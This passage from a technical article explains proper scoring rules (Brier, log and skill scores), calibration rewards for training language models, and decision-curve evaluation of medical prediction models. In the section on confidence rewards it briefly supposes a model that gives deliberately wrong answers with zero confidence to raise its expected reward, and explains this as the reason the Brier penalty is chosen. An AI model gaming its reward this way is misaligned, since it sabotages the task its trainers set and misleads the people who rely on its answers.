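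Infinite losses are a practical problem with human forecasters. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which looks for signs of skill in forecasters' written justifications, uses the Brier score and notes that the log score would require adjusting predictions of exactly 0 and 1, which were not uncommon in its data. The size of the adjustment can change how forecasters rank. If an analyst replaces 0 with 0.001 in Jewson's example, the expected log score is 0.692, slightly better than the 0.693 of someone who always says 50%. With 0.0001 instead, the score is 0.92, clearly worse. An evaluator who chooses the log score should therefore announce the smallest permitted probability in advance.

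Among forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. The choice often makes little difference to rankings. Students in a decision analysis course at Stanford University take an exam in which they assign probabilities to four possible answers. Bickel rescored the exams of 1,030 students and found a rank correlation of 0.991 between the two scores for the whole exam. The correlation was lower, at 0.864, in an older experiment in which 72 people forecast stock prices in five categories. The choice therefore matters more for a close contest, or for forecasts near 0 and 1, than for telling good forecasters from bad ones.

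### Rewarding language models for stated confidence

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a wrong answer, so this reward doesn't encourage the model to report how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence c along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier score of c from the reward for correctness.

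If the answer has a probability s of being correct, the expected reward is

s − [(c − s)² + s(1 − s)] = s² − (c − s)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting c = s, which gives an expected reward of s². Since s² rises with s, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. A reward for calibration alone would not encourage this choice, because the model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

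Subtracting the log score instead of the Brier score would create the same problem. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the log score's penalty for uncertainty rises infinitely steeply from s = 0. The Brier score's upper limit is a matter of preference in most evaluations, but it is essential here because a language model, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the outcome it predicts by choosing its answer.

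Damani and colleagues tested the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. In a separate run, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

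| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | None | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
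| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Five other sets, after mathematics training | None | 47.8% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 50.9% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the kinds of questions used in training, the Brier term greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than no training. The Brier term improved calibration there, but the error was still large, at 0.21 or 0.25. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions was higher with the Brier term after HotpotQA training and lower after mathematics training.

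On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's confidence was little guide to whether its answers were right. Its Brier score and calibration error in the table are both 0.37, exactly what a model would get by claiming to be certain of every answer and being right 63% of the time. If it had stated 63% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. That constant confidence would have achieved most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21. The rest reflects some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model trained with the Brier term gave a correct answer more confidence than an incorrect one in 69% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 50%, or chance, for the correctness-only model.

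Extra reflection does not explain the gain from the Brier term. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, and leaving the analysis out shortened its output by more than half.

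They also trained separate models to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, some with the log score and some with the Brier score. These models do not choose the answers, so they cannot lower their loss by making answers wrong. On unfamiliar questions, the log score gave the lower calibration error after HotpotQA training (0.24 against 0.33), and the Brier score gave the lower error after mathematics training (0.27 against 0.33). When the models trained on mathematics were tested on mathematics problems, both losses gave 0.10. Neither loss was consistently better for training, which fits the theory, since both are strictly proper.

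These results come from one small model, and later work has extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward but also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, not just at the end. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the reward to train models to reason about a distribution of possible answers. A model that gives only a single answer with a single confidence can be inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues asked their model the same unfamiliar question several times, its average confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

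## Scoring predictions by the decisions they lead to

Someone who knows which decision a forecast will inform can score the forecast by the loss from acting on it. A gardener who covers her plants whenever the forecast chance of frost is at least 20% will cover them whether the forecast is 30% or 90%. Those two forecasts have very different Brier and log scores, but they lead to the same loss because she does the same thing in either case.

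### Costs and the decision threshold

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use a model of such decisions that goes back to a 1922 paper on weather warnings and that Brier himself used in 1955. Protection costs C whether or not the event comes. Going without protection costs L if the event comes and nothing if it does not. Someone with perfect foresight would pay C before every event and nothing otherwise. Compared with that ideal, acting needlessly wastes C, and failing to act before an event costs an extra L − C. Dividing both by L and writing c for C/L gives

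- cost of a false positive (acting when no event follows): c
- cost of a false negative (not acting when the event follows): 1 − c
- cost of a correct decision: 0

If the event has probability p, acting has an expected loss of c(1 − p) and not acting has an expected loss of (1 − c)p. Acting has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than c, so c is the decision threshold. A threshold of 10% means that a false negative causes nine times as much loss as a false positive, and a threshold of 50% means that they cause the same loss.

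For a model that has made n predictions, the decision cost at threshold c is

D(c) = c × (false positives / n) + (1 − c) × (false negatives / n).

### Net benefit in a study of ovarian tumors

Medical researchers usually report the same information as a gain instead of a loss. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain the method with ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The estimate can help the surgeon choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, and 10% is a common recommendation.

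The study covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumor. At a threshold of 10%, the model sorted them as follows:

| Predicted risk | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Net benefit is the share of true positives minus the share of false positives, after converting false positives into the same units:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × c/(1 − c).

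At a threshold of 10%, c/(1 − c) is one ninth, so the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443. A perfect model would reach 0.485, the share of women with a malignant tumor.

The figure means little without a comparison to what would happen without a model. Giving nobody the advanced operation has a net benefit of 0. Giving it to everyone has a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894)/9 = 0.428, so ADNEX adds only about 0.014. Compared with operating on everyone, ADNEX misses 20 malignant tumors but spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation. If sparing nine women is worth as much as catching one malignant tumor, sparing 296 is worth catching about 33. Subtracting the 20 missed tumors leaves a gain equivalent to catching 13 more malignant tumors among the 894 women.

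Net benefit and decision cost carry the same information at any one threshold. If π is the share of cases in which the event happens, then

net benefit = π − D(c)/(1 − c).

D(0.1) is (0.1 × 164 + 0.9 × 20)/894 = 0.0385. Dividing this by 0.9 and subtracting the result from 0.485 gives 0.443 again. Since π and c are the same for every model tested on these women, the model with the lowest D(c) has the highest net benefit.

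Analysts often plot net benefit against the threshold in a "decision curve", which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either default policy at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Someone choosing a model may not know what threshold its users will have. Suppose every c from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each user acts when the predicted probability p is at least c. If the event happens, the users who made a mistake are those with c above p, and each of them bears a cost of 1 − c. The average cost over all users is

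∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

If the event does not happen, the mistaken users are those with c at or below p, and each bears a cost of c. The average is

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

A prediction's decision cost, averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is half its squared error. The Brier score is therefore twice the average of this cost over all predictions. The elementary score in a Murphy diagram is the decision cost at a single threshold.

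Flores and colleagues state the theorem without the factor of two, equating the Brier score with the average cost, although the proof in their appendix arrives at twice the average. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, avoid the factor by making the costs of the two errors add up to 2 instead of 1. The factor never changes which model is better, but it matters when converting a score into a cost. In the ovarian study, ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133, which corresponds to an average decision cost of 0.067 over all thresholds.

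The log score comes from the same calculation if each threshold has the weight mentioned earlier, 1/(c(1 − c)). If the event happens, the weighted cost is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −log p,

and if it does not, the same steps give −log(1 − p). These weights spread importance evenly over the logarithm of the odds, c/(1 − c). Thresholds with odds between 1 to 100 and 1 to 10 therefore count as much in total as those with odds between 1 to 10 and 1 to 1. The log score suits an evaluator who expects many users with extreme costs, such as operators of dams or nuclear plants. It also becomes clear why a forecast of 0 has an infinite log score when the event happens. The forecast leaves every user unprotected, including those with the tiniest thresholds, and the total weight on tiny thresholds has no limit.

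Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, puts all the weight on c = ½. Each error then has a loss of ½, so the average decision loss is half the error rate.

| Measure | Thresholds that count |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with a cutoff of 50% | Only 50% |
| Net benefit | Only the threshold chosen by the analyst |
| Brier score | All, equally |
| Log score | All, with more weight near 0 and 1 |

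Flores and colleagues object to accuracy because it gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, though they are seldom equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, a wrongful imprisonment would count the same as a wrongful release. Flores and colleagues used a language model to identify the measures reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions reported accuracy. Proper scores such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15%.

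### When users do not take the probabilities at face value

The link between the Brier score and decision cost depends on users setting their cutoff equal to c. That is the best cutoff if the model is well calibrated, but a user who knows that a model's probabilities are exaggerated could choose a different one. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) shows how much the choice of cutoff matters by comparing two models on the same data. Model A ranks cases better than the other model, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated. The comparison assumes that all values of c are equally likely and that the two costs add up to 2.

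| How users choose whom to act on | Average cost, model A | Average cost, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability above 50%, whatever the costs | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Predicted probability above c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Top-ranked share 1 − c of cases, whatever their probabilities | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B is better for users who take the predicted probabilities at face value, which is why it has the better Brier score. But model A has the lowest cost in the table when users rely only on its ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that expected cost depends on both the model and the rule for using it.

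They also found that absolute error is the right measure of a probability forecast for a user who picks a cutoff at random, without regard to costs. If the forecast is p and the event happens, this user fails to act with probability 1 − p, and the average cost of that mistake is ½, so the average decision cost is half the absolute error. Few people would choose to make decisions this way, which is another argument against scoring probabilities by MAE.

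Millard and colleagues suggest plotting a model's actual cost at each threshold next to the lowest cost that any cutoff could have achieved. A gap between the curves shows where better calibration would help. For ADNEX with costs of nine to one, moving the cutoff from 10% to 6%, the best value in the data, would have lowered the decision cost from 0.0385 to 0.0355. The lower curve is a limit, because choosing cutoffs after seeing the outcomes makes the cost slightly lower than users would achieve.

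### The objection that nobody has most of these thresholds

An average over every threshold from 0 to 1 includes many that would be absurd for a particular decision. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that this makes the Brier score unfit for choosing which test or model doctors should use. Its main example is a dangerous condition that is easy to cure if doctors find it early, such as an aggressive infection that responds to antibiotics. If leaving the infection untreated is 19 times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, the threshold for treatment is a 5% probability of infection.

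In the paper's example, 20% of patients have the condition. A sensitive test detects 95% of the patients who have it but correctly rules it out in only 50% of those who do not. A specific test detects only 50% but correctly rules it out in 95%. The other options are treating everyone, treating no one, and using one of four versions of a prediction model that differ only in calibration.

| Option | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
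|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, well calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model, overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model, underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Model, severely underestimates risk | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |

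The specific test has a far better Brier score, although the sensitive test is clearly preferable for this condition. Treating no one scores better than treating everyone, even though it would leave every infected patient untreated. The model that underestimates risk also scores better than the one that overestimates it, although overestimating would be the safer mistake here.

Per 100 patients, the sensitive test detects the condition in 9 more people who have it than the specific test does, but it also produces 36 more false positives. The sensitive test is therefore better if a false negative does more than four times as much harm as a false positive, which means at any threshold below 20%. The Brier score ranks the specific test higher because it gives 80% of its weight to thresholds above 20%, where that test is better. This ranking is correct for an average over all thresholds, but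 the average includes thresholds such as 60%, and no doctor would wait for a 60% chance of a deadly infection before prescribing antibiotics.

Part of the large gap comes from treating a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0. With these predictions, users make the same decision at every threshold, and the Brier score equals the error rate. Assel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the actual frequency of the condition after each result. The gap shrank, but the specific test still had the better Brier score, at 0.117 against 0.139.

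Assel and colleagues cite a real example of this problem, a comparison of rules for diagnosing Zika infection. A rule with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity, even though the second rule would miss most infections. They also show that the Brier score can favor a test that is too sensitive when 70% of patients have a condition but treatment is so harmful that the threshold for treating is 80%.

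These results are consistent with the Brier score being proper. Among the four versions of the prediction model, the well-calibrated one has the best Brier score and the best net benefit at all three thresholds. The conflicts arise between flawed models or between tests that contain different information, where consistent losses can rank predictions differently.

Their finding that net benefit always chose the right option is weaker evidence for net benefit than it seems, because they used the relative harm of the two errors to decide which option was right, and net benefit takes that relative harm as an input. They acknowledge that clinical judgment is "hardwired" into the measure. They also say they have no general argument against the Brier score and have used it themselves in the early stages of developing models, but they object to using it to decide what should go into clinical practice.

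### Averaging over a plausible range

Flores and colleagues, whose paper appeared in revised form in 2026, accept that implausible thresholds should not count. They reply that one can simply leave them out and still average over the rest. If the plausible thresholds run from a to b, any prediction below a is moved up to a and any prediction above b is moved down to b. Call the result p*. For thresholds spread evenly over the range, the average decision cost is

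- ((1 − p*)² − (1 − b)²) / (2(b − a)), if the event happens
- (p*² − a²) / (2(b − a)), if it does not

The printed theorem again omits the 2 in each denominator. With a range of 5% to 20%, a prediction of 50% counts as 20%. Its loss is zero if the event happens, because every user in the range would have acted. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives half the ordinary squared error.

For the infection example, the average decision costs over thresholds from 5% to 20% are 0.059 for the sensitive test, 0.093 for the specific test, 0.100 for treating everyone and 0.175 for treating no one. The sensitive test is now the best, and treating everyone is better than treating no one. The order by net benefit at 5% is the same, except that treating everyone ranks above the specific test. Treating everyone is better than the specific test only at thresholds below about 12%, and the specific test's advantage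 over the rest of the range outweighs this.

Flores and colleagues also reran the simulation of Assel's four prediction models, but their results do not match the original. Their well-calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.139, and it does worse than the model that underestimates risk. In a simulation of a million cases, distorting correct probabilities would not improve a proper score, so the results for the four models are not reliable evidence for the bounded score. The results for the two tests and the two default policies agree with the calculation above.

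Flores and colleagues' main example is tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they recommend it. An older standard is 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and 2% is also common. The researchers compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained one of the XGBoost versions to concentrate on decisions at the 2% threshold.

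| Model | Brier score | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, trained for a 2% threshold | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The specialized model is by far the worst on the ordinary Brier score but the best over the range that matters for tamoxifen. Dividing the bounded scores by the width of the range changes their size but not their ratio. The specialized model's average decision loss is about 18% lower. Small changes to the range do not alter this result, but widening it towards 0 and 1 eventually reverses it because the model's losses rise steeply at higher thresholds.

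This result comes from one data set, and a model trained for a particular range should do well there. It still shows that the full Brier score can lead to the wrong choice of model when the decision is known. The specialized model would be poor for telling women their risk, or for a later decision with a higher threshold, such as preventive surgery. The bounded score does not reflect these faults. It is proper but not strictly proper, since it gives the same score to every prediction below the range, and likewise to every prediction above it.

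### What recalibration did to 32 measures

ADNEX had underestimated the risk in the ovarian study, where 23% more tumors were malignant than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the model's predictions. The correction has two coefficients and leaves the ranking of the women unchanged. They then compared 32 measures before and after. Some of them were:

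| Measure | Properness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Strictly proper | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log score, average per woman | Strictly proper | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Net benefit at 10% | Proper | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Proper | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Mean absolute error | Improper | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Accuracy at 10% | Improper | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 at 10% | Improper | 0.818 | 0.756 |

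The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant tumor has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen benign one. F1 combines the share of malignant tumors that the model classifies as malignant with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Higher values are better for accuracy, F1, net benefit and the area under the curve.

All the strictly proper measures improved, and the merely proper ones improved or stayed the same. Accuracy fell by ten percentage points, even though the probabilities had become more accurate. Recalibration raised the predicted risks, which moved more women above the 10% threshold for recommending the advanced operation. The number above the threshold rose from 414 to 427 among women with malignant tumors and from 164 to 269 among women with benign tumors. Accuracy fell because this added 13 correct decisions and 105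 wrong ones. But that is only about eight unnecessary operations for each additional malignant tumor found, fewer than the nine that a 10% threshold allows.

The gain in net benefit is tiny, equivalent to finding about one more malignant tumor among the 894 women with no extra false positives. Net benefit at the 10% threshold changes only for women whose predictions crossed it, whereas the Brier score also reflects corrections to everyone else's probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction and measured the improvement on the same women, but because the correction has only two coefficients, this should have exaggerated the improvement very little.

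Although some improper measures got worse, mean absolute error improved slightly, and so did the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of malignancy above and below the threshold. Improper measures can move in the right direction, but they don't do so reliably.

Van Calster and colleagues judged each measure by whether it was proper and whether it had a clear purpose, either to describe statistical performance or to weigh the costs of decisions. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and F1 met neither. They recommend four items as essential for any report on a medical prediction model:

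- the area under the ROC curve
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, separately for patients with and without the event

The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), has the same counts and the same four recommendations.

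The Brier and log scores meet both criteria but are not on the list. Van Calster and colleagues consider them useful for comparing models on the same data, but think readers learn more from seeing ranking and calibration reported separately. Vickers, who helped to invent decision curves, coauthored both this guidance and the 2017 criticism of the Brier score, so the two are not independent endorsements of net benefit. Still, the arithmetic of the ovarian study supports the advice against using accuracy and F1 at a threshold of 10%.

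### Unknown costs and differing patients

If one model has the lower decision cost at every plausible threshold, it is the better choice however the thresholds are weighted. When the models' cost curves cross, someone has to choose the weights, and no choice is neutral. For ADNEX, clinicians agreed only that the threshold lies between 5% and 40%. Spreading the weight evenly over the probabilities in that range puts half of it below 22.5%, while spreading it evenly over the log-odds, as the log score does, puts half of it below about 16%. Either choice could be presented as expressing ignorance about the threshold, but the two can favor different models.

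*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) instead weights the thresholds by a smooth curve that peaks at a value chosen by experts. One such curve, the Beta(2, 8) distribution, peaks at 12.5% and has about 86% of its weight between 5% and 40%. Flores and colleagues object that experts would also have to judge how spread out the curve should be, which is hard, so they prefer to ask only for the two ends of a range. However, a range gives full weight to thresholds just inside it and none to those just outside.

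A harder problem arises when patients have different thresholds because they value the outcomes differently. Net benefit and decision cost always rank two models the same way at a single threshold, but, as Millard and colleagues stress, their averages over several thresholds can rank the models differently. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a threshold of 10% and half have one of 50%. Model A's net benefit is 0.010 higher than model B's for the first half, and B's is 0.015 higher than A's for the second, so B has the higher average net benefit. Multiplying these differences by 1 − c, where c is the threshold, converts them to differences in decision cost of 0.009 in A's favor and 0.0075 in B's, so A has the lower average decision cost.

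The disagreement comes from what each measure holds fixed. Net benefit assumes that treating someone who has the disease is worth the same to every patient, and that only the harm of unnecessary treatment varies. Decision cost, in the version that Flores and colleagues use, assumes that untreated disease is equally bad for everyone and that the burden of treatment varies, whether or not the patient has the disease. They argue that this is more realistic for prostate cancer, because men may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment would be to live with. Average net benefit doesn't account for the fact that a man who dreads those side effects gains less from treatment even if he has cancer.

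Their assumption can also fail. Surgery may be a greater burden for a patient with the disease than for one without it, and missing a cancer may do more harm to a 40-year-old than to a 90-year-old. Assel and colleagues mention a similar limitation of net benefit, which requires that, apart from differences in preference, the benefits and harms of treatment vary little between patients. If older patients have both higher risks and more to lose from surgery, an average that treats thresholds as unrelated to risk will misstate the overall harm. An analyst could give each patient a separate threshold, but would then need information about preferences and harms that few data sets contain.

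In one situation, the disagreement about costs disappears. Suppose a hospital has K intensive-care beds and will fill all of them with the patients whom the model ranks highest. If P patients need a bed and the model finds T of them, there are K − T false positives and P − T false negatives. The total cost is

c(K − T) + (1 − c)(P − T) = cK + (1 − c)P − T.

Only T depends on the model, so whatever the value of c, the best model is the one that gives the most beds to patients who need them.

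## Comparing loss between populations

Suppose one hospital reports a Brier score of 0.06 for its model, and another reports 0.17 for a different model. The model with the lower score may be better, or it may have been tested on patients whose outcomes are easier to predict. The ranking can also depend on which loss the hospitals report.

### How loss and case mix affect the ranking

Model 1 is wrong by 2 on every case. Model 2 is wrong by 1 on ordinary cases and by 8 on hard ones. If a share r of the cases is hard, model 2 has

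- MAE = (1 − r) × 1 + r × 8 = 1 + 7r
- MSE = (1 − r) × 1 + r × 64 = 1 + 63r

Model 1 has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4 in every population.

| Share of hard cases | MAE, model 1 | MAE, model 2 | MSE, model 1 | MSE, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1.14 | 4 | 2.26 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.70 | 4 | 7.30 |
| 20% | 2 | 2.40 | 4 | 13.60 |

Model 2 has the lower MSE and MAE when 2% of cases are hard, and model 1 does when 20% are. At 10%, model 1 has the lower MSE but model 2 has the lower MAE, because the MSE ranking switches at 4.8% hard cases and the MAE ranking at 14.3%. As with the imperfect forecasts discussed earlier, the two rankings would still differ with more data.

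Suppose that a clinic tests only model 2 and a hospital tests only model 1. Hard cases make up 2% of the clinic's cases and 20% of the hospital's. The clinic reports an MSE of 2.26 and the hospital an MSE of 4, so model 2 looks better. If the hospital switched to model 2, its MSE would rise from 4 to 13.6.

### Prevalence and the null model

Populations also differ in their irreducible loss, the loss that no model with the same inputs can remove. For yes-or-no outcomes, part of this difference comes from the prevalence π, the share of cases in which the event happens. The null model, which predicts π for everyone, has a Brier score of π(1 − π), the variance of the outcome.

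| Prevalence | Brier score of the null model | Log score of the null model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

A Brier score of 0.01 is therefore excellent for an event that happens half the time, but a model can reach it for a 1% event without telling any two cases apart. (Van Calster and colleagues give 0.09 as the null model's score at a prevalence of 1%, but that is the value for 10%.)

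The same problem arises in research on language models. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) evaluate "assessors", programs that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. An assessor that always predicts the model's overall success rate has a Brier score of 0.25 if that rate is 50%, but 0.0475 if it is 95%. If the model always fails, an assessor can score 0 simply by always predicting failure. The researchers therefore advise against using the Brier score to compare assessors for different language models.

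Hoessly shows with simulations how misleading such comparisons can be. An error of ten percentage points in the predicted risk adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, but if everyone's true risk is 20% instead of 10%, the expected score of perfect predictions is 0.07 higher. The population can therefore affect the score much more than the errors do. In the table, "excess" is the model's score minus the score of perfect predictions for the same people, and the skill score uses the null model as its reference.

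| Population | Prevalence | Predictions | Brier score | Excess | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | 7% | True risk plus ten points | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| Smoking | 26% | Perfect | 0.168 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Risks spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | True risk plus random error of up to 20 points | 0.179 | 0.012 | 0.28 |
| Risks concentrated around 50% | 50% | Perfect | 0.200 | 0 | 0.20 |

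Rankings can be misleading even when the populations have the same prevalence, not only when prevalence differs greatly, as it does between osteoporosis and smoking. In the last two rows, the event happens to half the people in both populations, yet the noisy model scores 0.179 and the perfect one 0.200.

To see why, let q be a person's true risk. The expected Brier score of perfect predictions is the average of q(1 − q), which equals

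π(1 − π) − Var(q).

When risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12 and perfect predictions score 0.167. In the other population, the risks follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which has few values near 0 and 1, so their variance is only 0.05 and the best possible score is 0.200. (Hoessly's text calls this distribution Beta(5,5), which would give about 0.227, but his table is correct.) Since nobody can observe true risks in real data, matching the prevalence does not ensure that two populations are equally hard to predict.

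### Raw loss, skill scores or a single population

One response is to compare the raw losses anyway, because they measure the errors that affect users. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much when the disease is hard to diagnose. Flores and colleagues suggest keeping losses in cost units when the cost of deploying a model must be weighed against unrelated options, and using a skill score to check whether the model is useful at all.

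Medical researchers disagree in a similar way about net benefit, whose maximum is the prevalence. Some divide it by the prevalence, so that a perfect model scores 1 in every population. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object to this because they consider prevalence an important part of a model's usefulness. Per 1,000 people, a perfect model finds 400 cases of a disease with a prevalence of 40% but only 10 cases of one with a prevalence of 1%. Undivided net benefit reflects this difference in usefulness, but Hoessly's simulations show that it is a poor measure of the model's quality.

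Skill scores try to remove the effect of the population by comparing each model with a simple reference. For a continuous outcome, the usual reference is a model that always predicts the mean, and the skill score is

R² = 1 − MSE / Var(Y).

The Brier skill score is the same formula applied to outcomes coded 0 or 1. McFadden's R² uses the log score instead. In Hoessly's comparison of osteoporosis and smoking, the skill score correctly ranks the perfect model (0.13) above the biased one (0.02). But for the two populations with a prevalence of 50%, it ranks the noisy model (0.28) above the perfect one (0.20).

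The highest skill score that a model can achieve in expectation under squared error is Var(m(X)) / Var(Y), where m(X) is again the best prediction from the inputs. This ratio is 0.33 when risks are spread evenly and 0.20 when they follow the Beta(2,2) distribution. A skill score therefore depends on how predictable the population is as well as how good the model is. The same is true for continuous outcomes. If a model of house prices has a root MSE of $50,000 in two cities, its R² is 0.75 in the city where prices have a standard deviation of $100,000 and 0.31 in the city where the standard deviation is $60,000.

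The skill score also depends on the choice of reference. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one region and 50% in another, and a forecaster always predicts the regional average. The skill score is zero within each region if the reference is that region's average. If an analyst pools equal numbers of days from both regions, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.17. A null model that predicts 30% everywhere scores 0.21, so the skill score rises to 0.19 only because the forecaster knows which region is wetter.

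A skill score can also reward dishonest forecasts if it divides by a reference loss that depends on the outcome, as an earlier example showed. Wilson (2008) calls skill scores only "asymptotically proper", because the incentive to forecast dishonestly fades as the sample grows. Dividing by a number fixed in advance doesn't create this incentive, because it only changes the units. Van Calster and colleagues classify the Brier skill score as strictly proper. This is exactly true if the null model's score is fixed and approximately true in large samples.

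Several different formulas are called "skill scores", so each needs to be checked separately. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests AI agents by replaying world events, includes a proof that its version is strictly proper. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues that the shortcomings of skill scores tend to outweigh their benefits.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use a different adjustment, which the decision theorist Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. If c is the language model's success rate and p is the assessor's prediction, the score for one question is

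- numerator: the squared error of predicting c, minus the squared error of predicting p
- denominator: c² if p is at or below c, and (1 − c)² if p is above c

A higher score is better. Always predicting c scores 0, and predicting every outcome correctly with certainty scores 1. The denominator depends on the prediction but not on the outcome, so the score remains proper if c is fixed in advance. If the true probability is q, the expected numerator is (c − q)² − (p − q)². This is positive only if p is closer to q than c is, which puts p on the same side of c as q. The denominator is constant on that side, so the expected score is highest when p = q.

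Winkler's score gives the null model the same score in every population, but the best possible score still varies between populations. When c is 50%, Winkler's score is identical to the ordinary skill score, so perfect predictions in Hoessly's two populations would get 0.33 and 0.20.

Adjusting for local conditions can also change which forecasts do best. SEEPS, a score for rainfall forecasts, uses penalties that depend on the local climate. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) shows that SEEPS favors wetter forecasts in dry climates and drier forecasts in wet climates, even when the forecasters have the same information.

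The remaining option is to compare models only within one population, where the irreducible loss cancels. Hoessly recommends this for the Brier score, as do Van Calster and colleagues. If one model's loss is 0.02 lower than another's on the same cases, the worse model's excess risk is at least 0.02, apart from sampling error, even though nobody knows the irreducible loss. However, someone has to run both models on the same cases, which may be impossible if a company keeps its model private. The result also applies only to that population, so a comparison made at the clinic in the earlier example would not apply to the hospital.

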